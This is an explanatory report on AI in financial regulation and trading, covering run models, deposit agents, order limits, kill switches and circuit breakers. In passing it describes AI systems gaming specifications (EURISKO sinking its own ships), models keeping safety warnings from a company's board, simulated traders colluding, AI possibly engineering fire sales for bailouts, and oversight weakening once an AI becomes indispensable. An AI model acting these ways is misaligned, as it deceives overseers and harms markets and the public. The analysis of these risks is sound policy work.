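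Banks could also experiment on the AI to find its limits. The AI could not prevent this by varying its answers at random, because regulators have to apply stable, published rules consistently. Suppose it objects when risky loans exceed some undisclosed share of a bank's assets. A bank that could put hypothetical cases to the AI could find that limit and lend right up to it. Ten yes-or-no answers would locate the limit to within a tenth of a percentage point, because each answer halves the remaining range.

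In a severe crisis, the goal changes. "Prevent the failure of large banks" is easy to write down but doesn't specify how much public money to spend or who should bear the losses. Political leaders usually make these decisions and may change the law to carry them out. Danielsson and Uthemann give Switzerland's handling of Credit Suisse in 2023 as an example. They also credit Sweden's central bank with inventing, in 1992, the splitting of a failing bank into a "good bank" and a "bad bank", an option that an instruction written a year earlier could not have listed.

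Daníelsson and colleagues express the problem as a formula. A regulator tells a machine to choose the policy x that makes f(x) as small as possible, but the true cost to society is

f(x) + z

Suppose a regulator tells an AI to minimise f(x), the cost of bank failures. The regulator leaves out z, the cost to households and companies of loans they can't get, because it has either not thought of z or finds it too complicated to spell out. A moderate policy might have f = 4 and z = 2, while a ban on almost all risky lending has f = 1 and z = 20. The AI chooses the ban because f is lower, which costs society 21 instead of 6. An AI program called EURISKO made a similar choice in a naval war game in 1981. It won by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could outmanoeuvre the others. The organisers changed the rules, and the following year it won again by using different loopholes.

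Human regulators also overlook costs. Daníelsson and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve entered the Great Depression worried about inflation and paid too little attention to falling prices and failing banks. But they argue that people can recognise a missing cost and revise their goal through established political procedures. The Federal Reserve, however, did not do so in time to prevent the Depression.

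Part of the 2019 argument is out of date. Daníelsson and colleagues wrote that AI could not reason about events it had not seen, and that nobody could ask it how it would respond to a hypothetical crisis, as one can ask a candidate for a central bank job. Language models can now answer such questions at length, but their answers do not guarantee how they would act. The models that kept safety warnings from a company's board had also acknowledged the danger. The rest of the argument applies even to a more capable system, because it would still have few crises to learn from and ministers would still change its goal halfway through one.

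### Six criteria for handing over a task

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for deciding whether an authority should use AI for a task. The table shows their ratings for fraud detection and for resolving a global crisis.

| Criterion | Question | Fraud detection | Global crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Very rare or none |
| Mutability | Do the rules change in response to events? | Very little | Completely |
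| Objectives | Are the goals clear enough to check actions against? | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority | Who would decide without AI? | One body | Many, in several countries |
| Responsibility | Can a person be held to account for damage? | Mostly | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | How bad are mistakes? | Small | Very severe |

The criterion of authority is less obvious than the others. When central bankers, ministers, judges and bankers settle a crisis together, each brings knowledge that may never have been written down, including what the others will accept. Danielsson and Uthemann think this knowledge makes the process robust, but an AI trained on documents would miss much of it. Responsibility matters because firms and regulators must answer for their decisions. A bank could dismiss its AI's misconduct as an accident, and a regulator might be unable to explain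 an AI's ruling to a court.

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the list does not show how to weigh a good answer against a bad one. For the failure of a small bank, for example, the goals are clear and a mistake does moderate harm, but data are limited and some of the rules change. Fraud detection's rating on mutability seems generous, because criminals change their methods even if the rulebook stays the same. AI can still cope with fraud because new cases arrive every day and each mistake does little harm, whereas in a global crisis there may be no second attempt.

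Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a compromise in which AI advises on crises and people decide would last. As managers see an AI succeed at simple, repetitive tasks, they come to trust it and give it harder ones. By the time a crisis arrives, officials may have no other analysis to compare with its advice, particularly if it presents them with one sensible option and one disastrous one. The 2019 paper called for a kill switch for any AI that regulates finance. Four years later, Danielsson and Uthemann warned that authorities might be unable to use one because the system would be performing essential functions.

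### A model of running and staying

Even if central banks keep AI out of crisis policy, private investors will use it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, adapt an economic model in which many small investors, some human and some AI, face a shock. Each chooses whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay. The financial system has a strength θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who get out reaches θ. The payoffs are:

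| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −c | b − c |

Here c is the cost of staying, such as the interest on a loan that finances the investment, and b is what the investment brings in if there is no crisis. Suppose c is 2 and b is 5. Staying gains 3 if the system survives and loses 2 if it does not. Staying is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks the chance of survival is above 40%.

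Investors don't know θ exactly, and they don't know what the others will do. Each has a slightly different estimate of θ and runs if it falls below some cut-off. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether most others have higher or lower estimates, and so regards every share of runners between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that this share stays below θ is therefore θ itself. The investor is indifferent between running and staying when

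θb − c = 0, or θ* = c/b = 0.4

A system with a strength below 0.4 suffers a run, even if it could have survived. For example, a system with a strength of 0.35 fails only if at least 35% of investors leave.

Danielsson and Uthemann then make AI investors faster. A human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, while an AI always succeeds, and anyone who fails to get out receives the same payoff as someone who stayed. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, the threshold becomes

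θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The term in square brackets is the share of attempted exits that succeed. When p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.20 if all investors are human, 0.30 if half are AI and 0.40 if all are AI. With AI investors, a rush to exit removes more money, which makes the system more fragile.

Whether AI prevents or hastens a crisis depends on how strong the system is. In this example, a system stronger than 0.40 is safe however many investors use AI. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI gives investors more accurate estimates, so it helps such a system by reducing the number who run by mistake. A system weaker than 0.20 fails with or without AI, but more investors run with AI. Between those values, AI can cause a crisis that would not otherwise happen. For example, a system with a strength of 0.35 survives until investors who use AI make up three-quarters of the market.

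The effect is large only when human investors are slow to get out. If they succeeded in getting out 95% of the time, replacing all of them with AI would raise the threshold only from 0.38 to 0.40.

Common data can make the outcome less predictable. If all investors see the same public signal, and it is precise enough compared with their private information, the model no longer has a single threshold. The outcome depends on what investors expect of each other, as in the simulated fund. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes this more likely because firms train similar systems on data from the same few vendors. But they also expect AI to make private estimates more accurate, which would make it less likely, and the model does not show which effect is stronger.

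The model also doesn't represent the passage of time. Investors all decide once, and speed only improves their chance of getting out. Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction that crises could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model.

In the abstract of the journal version, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) include the objectives given to AI among the factors that decide whether it stabilises the system. The equations for speed leave this out, since humans and AI have the same payoffs. A small change to the example shows why it matters. Suppose owners tell their agents to avoid losses above all, and the agents treat a loss of 2 as if it were 6. In a market made up entirely of such agents, the threshold rises from 0.40 to

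6 / (3 + 6) ≈ 0.67

A cautious instruction that seems sensible for each owner would therefore bring down systems that would otherwise have been safe.

### Customers' agents and bank deposits

Bank deposits fit this model well because many people leave their savings where they are even when another bank pays more. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed how AI might change this in his talk *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, given in Milan on 16 November 2026. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. An agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr's warning that if many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before banks could raise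 cash or regulators could step in. CNA reports that he was concerned even about legitimate agents acting for real customers.

Such a run could begin without anyone doubting the bank. A sound bank might have $10 billion of deposits and $1 billion of cash. If a rival raises its interest rate slightly and agents move 15% of the deposits, the bank has to find another $500 million quickly by borrowing or selling assets. Other agents may take those sales as a sign of trouble and withdraw money too. An instruction to find a safe account with a good rate is harmless when one customer's agent follows it but dangerous when many do, as portfolio insurance was in 1987.

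Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons why agents are unlikely to sweep deposits out of banks soon. Inertia is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but it offers less protection once customers have given agents permission to move their money. The danger therefore depends mainly on how many customers give that permission. Barr was describing a possible run, but he said that large banks were already encountering agents that tried to act in customers' accounts without the banks being able to verify that they were genuine or had permission. He gave no figures.

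Barr called for strict authentication, technical limits on what agents can do, and the customer's explicit consent to each action. Requiring consent to each transfer would slow a run, because agents would have to wait for customers to respond, but it would also remove much of the reason for having an agent.

### Supervisors' own AI and direct links to banks

Danielsson and Uthemann's paper on crises proposes that authorities build their own AI systems, keep a register of the AI that financial firms use for critical functions, and connect their systems directly to the firms'. Before changing a rule or intervening in a market, a regulator's AI would query each firm's AI about how it would respond. It would add up the responses, send the result back and query the firms' systems again until it could estimate the final effect. The Bank of England has run a similar but slower exercise with only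 two rounds.

Links that let the regulator ask firms' AIs how they would react to a rule could help with the problem that the financial system reacts to control, because the regulator would learn about the reactions before acting. But a firm's AI with a profit objective would have a reason to give whatever answer leads to a more lenient rule. The links could also create the common signal that makes self-fulfilling runs possible in Danielsson and Uthemann's own model. If every firm's AI learns that most others would sell after a 10% fall in prices, each has more reason to sell first.

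A regulator that used the same AI model as the banks might share their blind spots. For this reason, Danielsson and Uthemann advised authorities in 2023 to use different systems from those of the firms they regulate. In a later paper, they consider it unlikely that authorities will develop such systems alone and expect them to rely on partnerships with private companies. They also suggest federated learning, in which firms help train a model without sharing their underlying data. This would protect confidential information but could make the firms' systems more alike.

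The links also would not determine what a regulator should aim for. They might show that one policy would save a bank at the expense of pensioners and another would do the reverse, but somebody would still have to choose between them. The links are therefore more useful for forecasting reactions than for deciding policy.

### Liquidity facilities that trigger automatically

A central bank uses a liquidity facility to lend money or buy assets when private lenders and buyers withdraw. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case whether to open one. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this may be too slow in a crisis driven by AI, and propose facilities that open automatically under conditions announced in advance. If the central bank were committed to stepping in after a certain fall in prices, AI investors would have no reason to adopt strategies that pay off only if prices fall further.

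The earlier example shows how this could work. Suppose the facility halves the loss from staying in a crisis, from 2 to 1. In a market where all investors are AI, the threshold falls from 0.40 to

1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25

A system with a strength of 0.35 is now safe. If investors believe the promise, nobody runs, and the central bank may never have to spend anything.

The obvious objection to the facility is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose lenders fear that a $100 bond could fall to $60, so they lend only $60 against it and the buyer has to provide $40. If the central bank promises to buy the bond at $80, lenders can safely lend $80. A fund with $40 of its own can now buy two bonds instead of one. If the price then falls to $80, the fund loses all $40 instead of $20. If enough funds do this, the strength of the system could drop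 from 0.35 to below 0.25, and the run would return despite the facility.

Moral hazard is a problem for discretionary bailouts as well as automatic facilities. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research finding that bailouts have become politically inevitable because middle-class voters expect them, so investors already have some reason to count on rescue. An announced trigger makes rescue more certain and lets traders plan around it. In their 2023 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann asked how to stop AI from deliberately creating fire sales or runs to trigger bailouts that benefit its owner. A trader with many $100 bonds could sell a few to push a thin market down to $80, then sell the rest to the central bank without lowering the price any further.

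The specification problem also applies to the trigger. A rule based on price would treat a bond that has fallen to $80 because buyers have panicked the same as one that has fallen to $80 because the borrower is in serious trouble. If the central bank pays $80 for a bond worth $50, it loses $30 on each one, and every owner has a reason to sell. The price itself may also be wrong, as it was for some collateral on Binance in October 2025. A central bank could reduce these dangers by accepting only sound assets and charging a high price for its help, but a machine would then have to judge, in the middle of a crisis, which assets were sound.

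Limits on the facility make it less effective against runs. A cap on total purchases would limit the central bank's losses, but investors could see when the money was about to run out and would have a reason to sell first. If officials could suspend the facility, they could stop it from buying worthless assets, but AI investors would have to guess whether it would buy as promised.

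## Trading controls in force: order limits, kill switches and trading halts

Existing trading controls mostly work without a judgment about whether a fall in prices is justified, which an automatic liquidity facility would need in the middle of a crisis. They block an order or stop trading when a number, such as the order's size or the speed of a price change, exceeds a set limit. The trading firm's own limits apply to a faulty order first. If the order passes them, the exchange can still refuse it, and market-wide rules can stop trading once prices have moved far enough.

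### The American rule for brokers

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It covers brokers that send orders to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, lists the stability of the financial system among the rule's aims.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is outside set limits. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through a broker can't loosen the limits on its own orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with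 the rule.

The rule requires "appropriate" limits but lets each broker choose the figures, and it does not mention a kill switch. Knight was subject to the rule in 2012, but the SEC could penalise the firm only after it had lost the money.

### The European standard, RTS 6

The EU's rules are far more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, covers firms that use trading algorithms. Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

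Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it on computers separate from those it trades with. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. A named person must then authorise its use, and the firm must set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders, its positions and the number of markets it trades in.

Once a year the firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. This test would not reveal that a rule such as "sell 9% of volume" can speed up selling as buyers disappear. The firm might discover this when checking that its systems meet the requirement to work in stressed markets, but only if it thought to simulate that kind of stress.

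RTS 6 requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm can override a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the order.

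Both the trader and independent risk staff must monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. If something goes wrong, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, an ability RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without cancelling everything.

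Judging by Knight's figures, if an alert had appeared after five seconds and staff had taken two minutes to decide, the firm would have stopped with about $310 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion.

A kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades, and stopping trading can also do harm, as it did in May 2010 when many market makers' systems paused at once. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly conditions. A firm can plan for this when it withdraws alone, but not easily when its competitors withdraw at the same time.

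### What supervisors added in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) assessed how ten firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but testing was weaker. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or did not appear to consider a wide range of market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. The FCA did not say how many firms had each weakness, and ten is a small sample. The pattern is still worrying because testing is the main defence against specification errors, and order limits mainly catch operational ones.

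The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, followed in February with its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls that European regulators began after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which happened during Citigroup's mistaken sale.

Several of ESMA's points apply to the Citigroup case. ESMA says that a block is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and that traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting up the order. For soft blocks, it recommends that traders have to actively dismiss the warning, for example by re-entering the order's details. This might not have helped at Citigroup, because the trader had typed the right number in the wrong field and might have typed 58 million again. Asking for the basket's value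 in dollars would have been a better test.

ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to both the parent order and each child order, and to ensure that the child orders together never exceed the parent, a check that Knight lacked in 2012.

Neither RTS 6 nor the law behind it specifically addresses AI, so ESMA explains how the existing rules apply. Trading is algorithmic if a computer chooses an order's price, quantity or timing, even if a person approves every order. A program that only points out an opportunity to a trader does not count, unless the trader then uses an algorithm to carry out the trade. RTS 6 therefore covers a language model that fills in the order form but may not cover one that writes research.

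RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change, but ESMA warns that in systems that keep learning, many small adjustments could add up to one without anybody testing the result. Suppose a firm retests its model only if retraining changes the typical order size by more than 10%. If each monthly retraining raises the order size by 5%, orders will be about 80% larger after a year, and the firm will never have retested the model.

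ESMA adds that firms should consider the full range of trading signals an AI system could produce when they set order limits, and that they must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A deep network's decisions are much harder to explain than those of a fixed numerical rule. The EU's AI Act adds little here because it does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

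### Price bands and cancelled trades

In Europe, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own ways of managing volatility, arrangements for suspending a member's access and a policy for cancelling trades.

Cancelling trades is the crudest of these remedies. The SEC notes that American exchanges' rules define which trades are "clearly erroneous". Any such definition needs a cut-off, which in May 2010 was a 60% price difference. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, while someone who had sold for $16.50 did not. Cancelling trades can also punish people who help to end a crash by buying. If a trader bought a share at $16 and resold it at $30, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the trader would have to buy the share again at $40 and would lose $10. The risk of such losses may deter buyers during a crash, when the market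 most needs them.

Price bands prevent trades at extreme prices, which reduces the need to cancel trades afterwards. The SEC first approved pauses for single shares, as a pilot, in June 2010. On 31 May 2012 it approved their replacement, limit up-limit down, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the standard band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. For most other shares above $3, it is 10%. If a share has averaged $50 and has a 5% band, nobody can sell it below $47.50, so an order can no longer trade against a one-cent stub quote. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

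Because the band moves with the average, it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average, well inside a 5% band, so it can lose 18% in 20 minutes without triggering a trading pause.

Index-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops all American share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

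### The controls against the incidents

The table compares these controls with the real incidents of 2010 to 2026.

| Incident | Controls in place and what they did | What would have stopped or limited the error |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after most of the fall. Index-wide halts did not trigger. | A lowest acceptable price on the sell order. Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades. |
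| Knight, 2012 | A $2 million position limit existed but could not block orders. | A check of child orders against parent orders, or a throttle. |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the $444 billion basket. The trader overrode the soft blocks. | A hard block on the basket's total value. |
| Binance, 2025 | The liquidation software worked, but with wrong collateral prices. | A check of those prices against other markets. |
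| Bithumb, 2026 | The exchange had omitted a requirement for several approvals. | A block on paying out more than it held. |
| Moonwell, 2026 | Managers cut limits on loans within minutes, but correcting the price required a vote and a five-day wait. | A block on sudden changes in a price feed. |

In most of these cases, a simple check would have been enough to stop the error. Knight and Citigroup already had versions of such a check, but these did not cover the faulty orders. The American and European rules for securities firms did not apply to the three crypto platforms, which had to design their own safeguards.

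The 2010 sale is the hardest case for today's firm-level rules because the seller intended to sell 75,000 contracts, and every small order was of normal size and near the market price. The closest remedy in ESMA's briefing is a suggestion that firms measure their orders' effect on the market during the day and adjust their limits accordingly. ESMA calls this good practice "when feasible", so a firm can comply with the rules without doing it.

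### When halts did harm: 24 August 2015

Halts cause problems of their own, and several arose in the American market on the morning of 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent share prices down sharply. Safeguards delayed the start of trading in many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Without prices for those shares, traders struggled to value exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and the funds' prices plunged. These falls set off 1,278 trading pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that SEC staff thought the opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse.

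Meanwhile, the index-wide halt failed to trigger. The SEC staff's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) describes what happened, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its main findings. The S&P 500 fund SPY fell 7.8%, and at live prices the shares it held were down 8%. But the official index fell only 5.2%, because it used prices only from each share's listing exchange. Five minutes after trading began, the New York Stock Exchange had opened just 38% of its companies in the index, and the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest.

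This was a specification error in a safeguard. The rule was meant to respond to a 7% fall in the market, but it relied on data that was partly three days old. A halt might not have helped much, though. SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt would have outlasted the worst of the fall.

The single-share pauses also missed some extreme moves. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below their previous close soon after opening, but trading paused in only one of them. One reason is that in 2015 the bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading.

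The consulting firm Cornerstone Research studied 462 exchange-traded funds for the SEC. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. In SPY and a Vanguard fund, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was about six times its usual width. Trading in an iShares fund was paused twice, and between the pauses its gap widened to more than 250 times the usual width. The funds hold essentially the same shares, so the value of those shares can't explain the difference. The pauses may explain some of it, but trading in the iShares fund must already have been disrupted to set off the first one.

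### China's four-day experiment and the magnet effect

China introduced an index-wide trading halt at the start of 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. According to MIT Sloan, the halt was triggered on two of its first four days, and China then quickly abolished it. On both days, 4 and 7 January, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming.

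Economists had already described why a halt might speed up a fall. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that traders who fear a halt will bring their trades forward. For example, imagine an investor who has to raise cash by the end of the day. Selling now means accepting $0.60 less per share than usual, while being locked in by a halt would cost $3 per share. Selling now is the better choice if the chance of a halt is above

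0.60 / 3 = 20%

As prices approach the limit that triggers a trading halt, the chance of being locked in rises for all investors at once. Each sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which gives other investors a reason to sell. This incentive was especially strong in China once trading resumed after the first halt, because a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day.

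*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) builds this "magnet effect" into a full model of a market. In the model, the more optimistic investors borrow to hold more shares. They can't reduce their debts during a halt, so they sell as one approaches, and the more pessimistic investors will buy only at a lower price. Volatility and trading volume rise sharply near the limit, which makes the halt more likely. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions.

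The model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that triggering halts by the level of volatility instead of the price might weaken the magnet effect. Investors would then have no fixed price threshold to trade ahead of, although a slow, steady fall might never trigger the halt.

### The case for halts

A falling market can resemble a run on a bank or fund. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) describe halts as regulators' standard but poorly understood tool against such runs. A pause gives potential buyers time to arrive, borrowers time to find cash, and firms time to discover a mistake. Citigroup's trader needed almost 14 minutes to find and cancel the faulty order. The pause in E-mini trading in 2010 may also have contributed to the recovery in its price.

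The evidence that pauses cause harm is also less clear than it seems. Pauses occur when markets are already in disorder, so poor trading conditions around them don't prove that the pauses caused them. In follow-up tests that the SEC describes, Cornerstone found that liquidity worsened about as much around price limits as it did around other large price moves. Either liquidity would have worsened without the limits, or traders had withdrawn because they expected a limit to take effect, which is a form of the magnet effect.

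In the magnet model, a halt can make investors better or worse off overall, according to the abstract of a 2023 draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt does more harm when people trade mainly to share risk, and can do good when their trading is mainly irrational speculation.

China's experience is strong evidence against limits that are close together and halts that last all day, but weaker evidence against halts in general. The American limits of 7% and 13% are six points apart, and neither closes the market for the day. Falling prices triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020, but the fall didn't reach 13% on any of those days. This shows that reaching one limit doesn't always cause prices to fall to the next, though four days are too few to show that the halts helped.

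### Errors that look normal

Nearly all these controls depend on errors producing abnormal orders or prices. Operational errors, such as a basket thousands of times too large, usually do, but specification errors often do not. A trading program with a hidden risk of a rare, enormous loss places ordinary orders for years, and the simulated traders that learned to collude traded less than they would have under competition, so no size limit would have stopped them. Price checks also need a correct reference price, which Binance did not have for some collateral in October 2025.

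Limits at individual firms can fail to prevent a danger that many firms create together. If 100 firms each sell $50 million of shares after the same signal, each order may be well within its firm's limit, but the total is $5 billion, more than the sell order of May 2010. Price bands and index-wide halts can respond to the combined effect, but only after prices have fallen. Testing could in principle reveal the problem earlier, but RTS 6 leaves that testing to each firm, and a firm does not have its competitors' algorithms to test against.

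## Safeguards proposed for autonomous trading agents

Since 2024, central bankers and international regulators have suggested ways to handle errors that look normal and dangers that many firms create together. Most of their proposals for trading agents are still ideas or voluntary guidance. The most ambitious is a market-wide halt for faulty AI.

### A halt that depends on the cause of a fall

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The question was one for the Bank of England's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank. She did not propose a design or say who would call the halt or which orders it would cover.

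Existing circuit breakers respond to price movements regardless of their cause. A halt specifically for faulty AI would require someone to identify the fault while prices were still falling, which can be difficult. American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 flash crash. In 2022, Citigroup staff watched the market fall and did not at first connect it with their firm's order.

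An exchange could act fastest, but it sees only the orders sent to its own market. A regulator could combine data from several markets, though its officials would need at least minutes to do so. The company that supplies a language model could cut off every firm using it, but it would not know whether those firms' orders were causing the fall in prices.

An official deciding whether to stop the market would face mostly false alarms. Suppose faulty AI causes a crash on one trading day in 1,000, and a warning system detects 90% of those days but also raises an alarm on 1% of the others. Over 1,000 days, it would give about 0.9 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Stopping the market at every alarm would be a mistake about 11 times out of 12.

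### How fast the halt would have to act

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how three recent language models reacted to false news about a share they owned. All three sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same in response to a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that cost the American technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

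Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way these models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Even without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

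The price-band rule for large American stocks did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. In real markets, the rule's 15-second wait may be too long for such an abrupt fall. Two automatic controls removed both effects. One froze agents' orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other set hard loss limits outside the model.

The 400-agent figure has no direct equivalent in a real market, because its importance depends on how much other trading the simulation contains. The speed of the fall is still a problem for Breeden's idea, because a halt would probably have to be automatic to help in such a crash, and an automatic halt would take effect before anyone could investigate the cause.

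A safeguard could, for example, stop AI orders whenever sales make up 90% of their volume in one minute. That rule would also stop agents selling for a good reason, such as a company's real bankruptcy, and would keep the price too high. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, similar agents brought prices closer to the true value as long as their information was correct.

### Which orders come from AI?

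European firms must already know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, but this does not determine which orders count as AI. Hall understood in 2024 that firms were using deep learning to find trading signals, then putting those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. A halt to AI trading would miss mistakes in the signals if it excluded orders from these programs, but could stop a large part of ordinary algorithmic trading if it included them.

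Small investors' agents add to the difficulty, because their orders reach the market through ordinary brokers. Wang and Saxena cite the American broker Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. Brokers could label these orders if they knew which customers used agents. But anyone whose labelled orders might be frozen would have reason to avoid the label, perhaps by having a person click "approve" on each order.

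Labelling trading agents with the name of their underlying model would be more useful than labelling them only as "AI". If one developer released a faulty update, authorities could stop the agents that used it and leave the others trading. Firms would have to keep the labels current, including when a supplier changed a model without changing its name.

### Hedges and market making during a halt

Suppose a bank buys $100 million of shares from a pension fund, and its AI agent sells futures in ten equal parts to offset the risk. If a halt on AI orders begins after the fourth sale, $60 million of the shares are unhedged, and a 5% fall costs the bank $3 million. Anticipating this, banks would hurry to finish their hedges when a halt looked likely, which would add to the selling. This rush, known as the magnet effect, has also been seen with ordinary halts.

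Halting AI trading agents could remove the highest bidders along with some of the sellers, because agents may also be placing buy orders. If an order book has buy orders for 1,000 shares at $10.00, 1,000 at $9.95 and 3,000 at $9.80, and AI market makers placed the first two, a halt that cancelled their orders would mean that a person selling 2,000 shares got $9.80 per share instead of an average of $9.975.

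Exempting orders that reduce risk would not solve this, because an agent that sells everything it owns is also reducing its risk, and sales of that kind caused the main crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Stopping AI sales while allowing AI purchases would keep the buyers in the market but leave the bank unable to finish its hedge. Stopping all traders would remove the need to identify which ones are AI, but index-wide halts already stop everyone, and trading could continue in related assets abroad.

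Breeden also mentioned limiting trading, which may be more practical than stopping it. If each agent could sell only a tenth of its position per minute, the orders from 400 agents would take ten minutes to arrive instead of one decision cycle. This would give other traders some time to discover that a headline was false. The bank could still complete its hedge, but it would take longer.

### Controls missing from published trading agents

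The controls that worked in the simulation are largely absent from academic designs for trading agents. Wang and Saxena examined 15 such designs and found that none of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. None described checking both a news item's source and whether other sources confirmed it. Seven of the 15 had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. A limit written into the prompt is weaker because the model may misread it or prioritize another goal.

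The seven code releases also contained no component for carrying out orders, which makes the missing limits less surprising. A regulated firm would have to add pre-trade controls before connecting such an agent to an exchange, but an amateur who copied a design might not add any. Builders do copy these designs, and the most widely used one has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects that interest them. The amateur's broker would have its own controls, but those might not flag one customer selling a normal number of shares.

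A hard limit also needs a rule for what happens when an agent reaches it. If the agent must sell, many agents with the same limit could sell at the same time, as funds using portfolio insurance did in 1987. If the agent must stop trading, it adds no further sales, but its owner may keep losing money on the position.

### Public-policy goals in an agent's objective

Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, also told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April that simulations could explore how agents' objective functions should take account of public-policy objectives, a question she raised again in June. Including those objectives would address the specification error in "maximise profit", which omits the public's interest in orderly markets.

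A simple version would subtract a penalty for disturbing the market:

reward = profit − λ × (fall in price caused by the agent)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Consider again a trader whose sales lower the price by a tenth of a cent per share. By selling 100 shares, the trader forces the liquidation of another 100 and makes $10. The price falls by 20 cents altogether. If λ is 60 cents for each cent of the fall, the penalty is $12 and the trade no longer pays. But if the formula counts only the 10 cents caused by the trader's own sales, the penalty is $6 and the trade still makes $4. The designer therefore has to estimate how other people will react.

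The penalty can also discourage useful trades. Suppose an agent learns that a share priced at $10.00 is worth $9.50. Without a penalty, it can profitably sell 500 shares, which brings the price down to $9.50. With the penalty, each sale costs an extra 6 cents, so the agent stops after 440 shares. This leaves the price at $9.56, and other investors then pay 6 cents too much per share.

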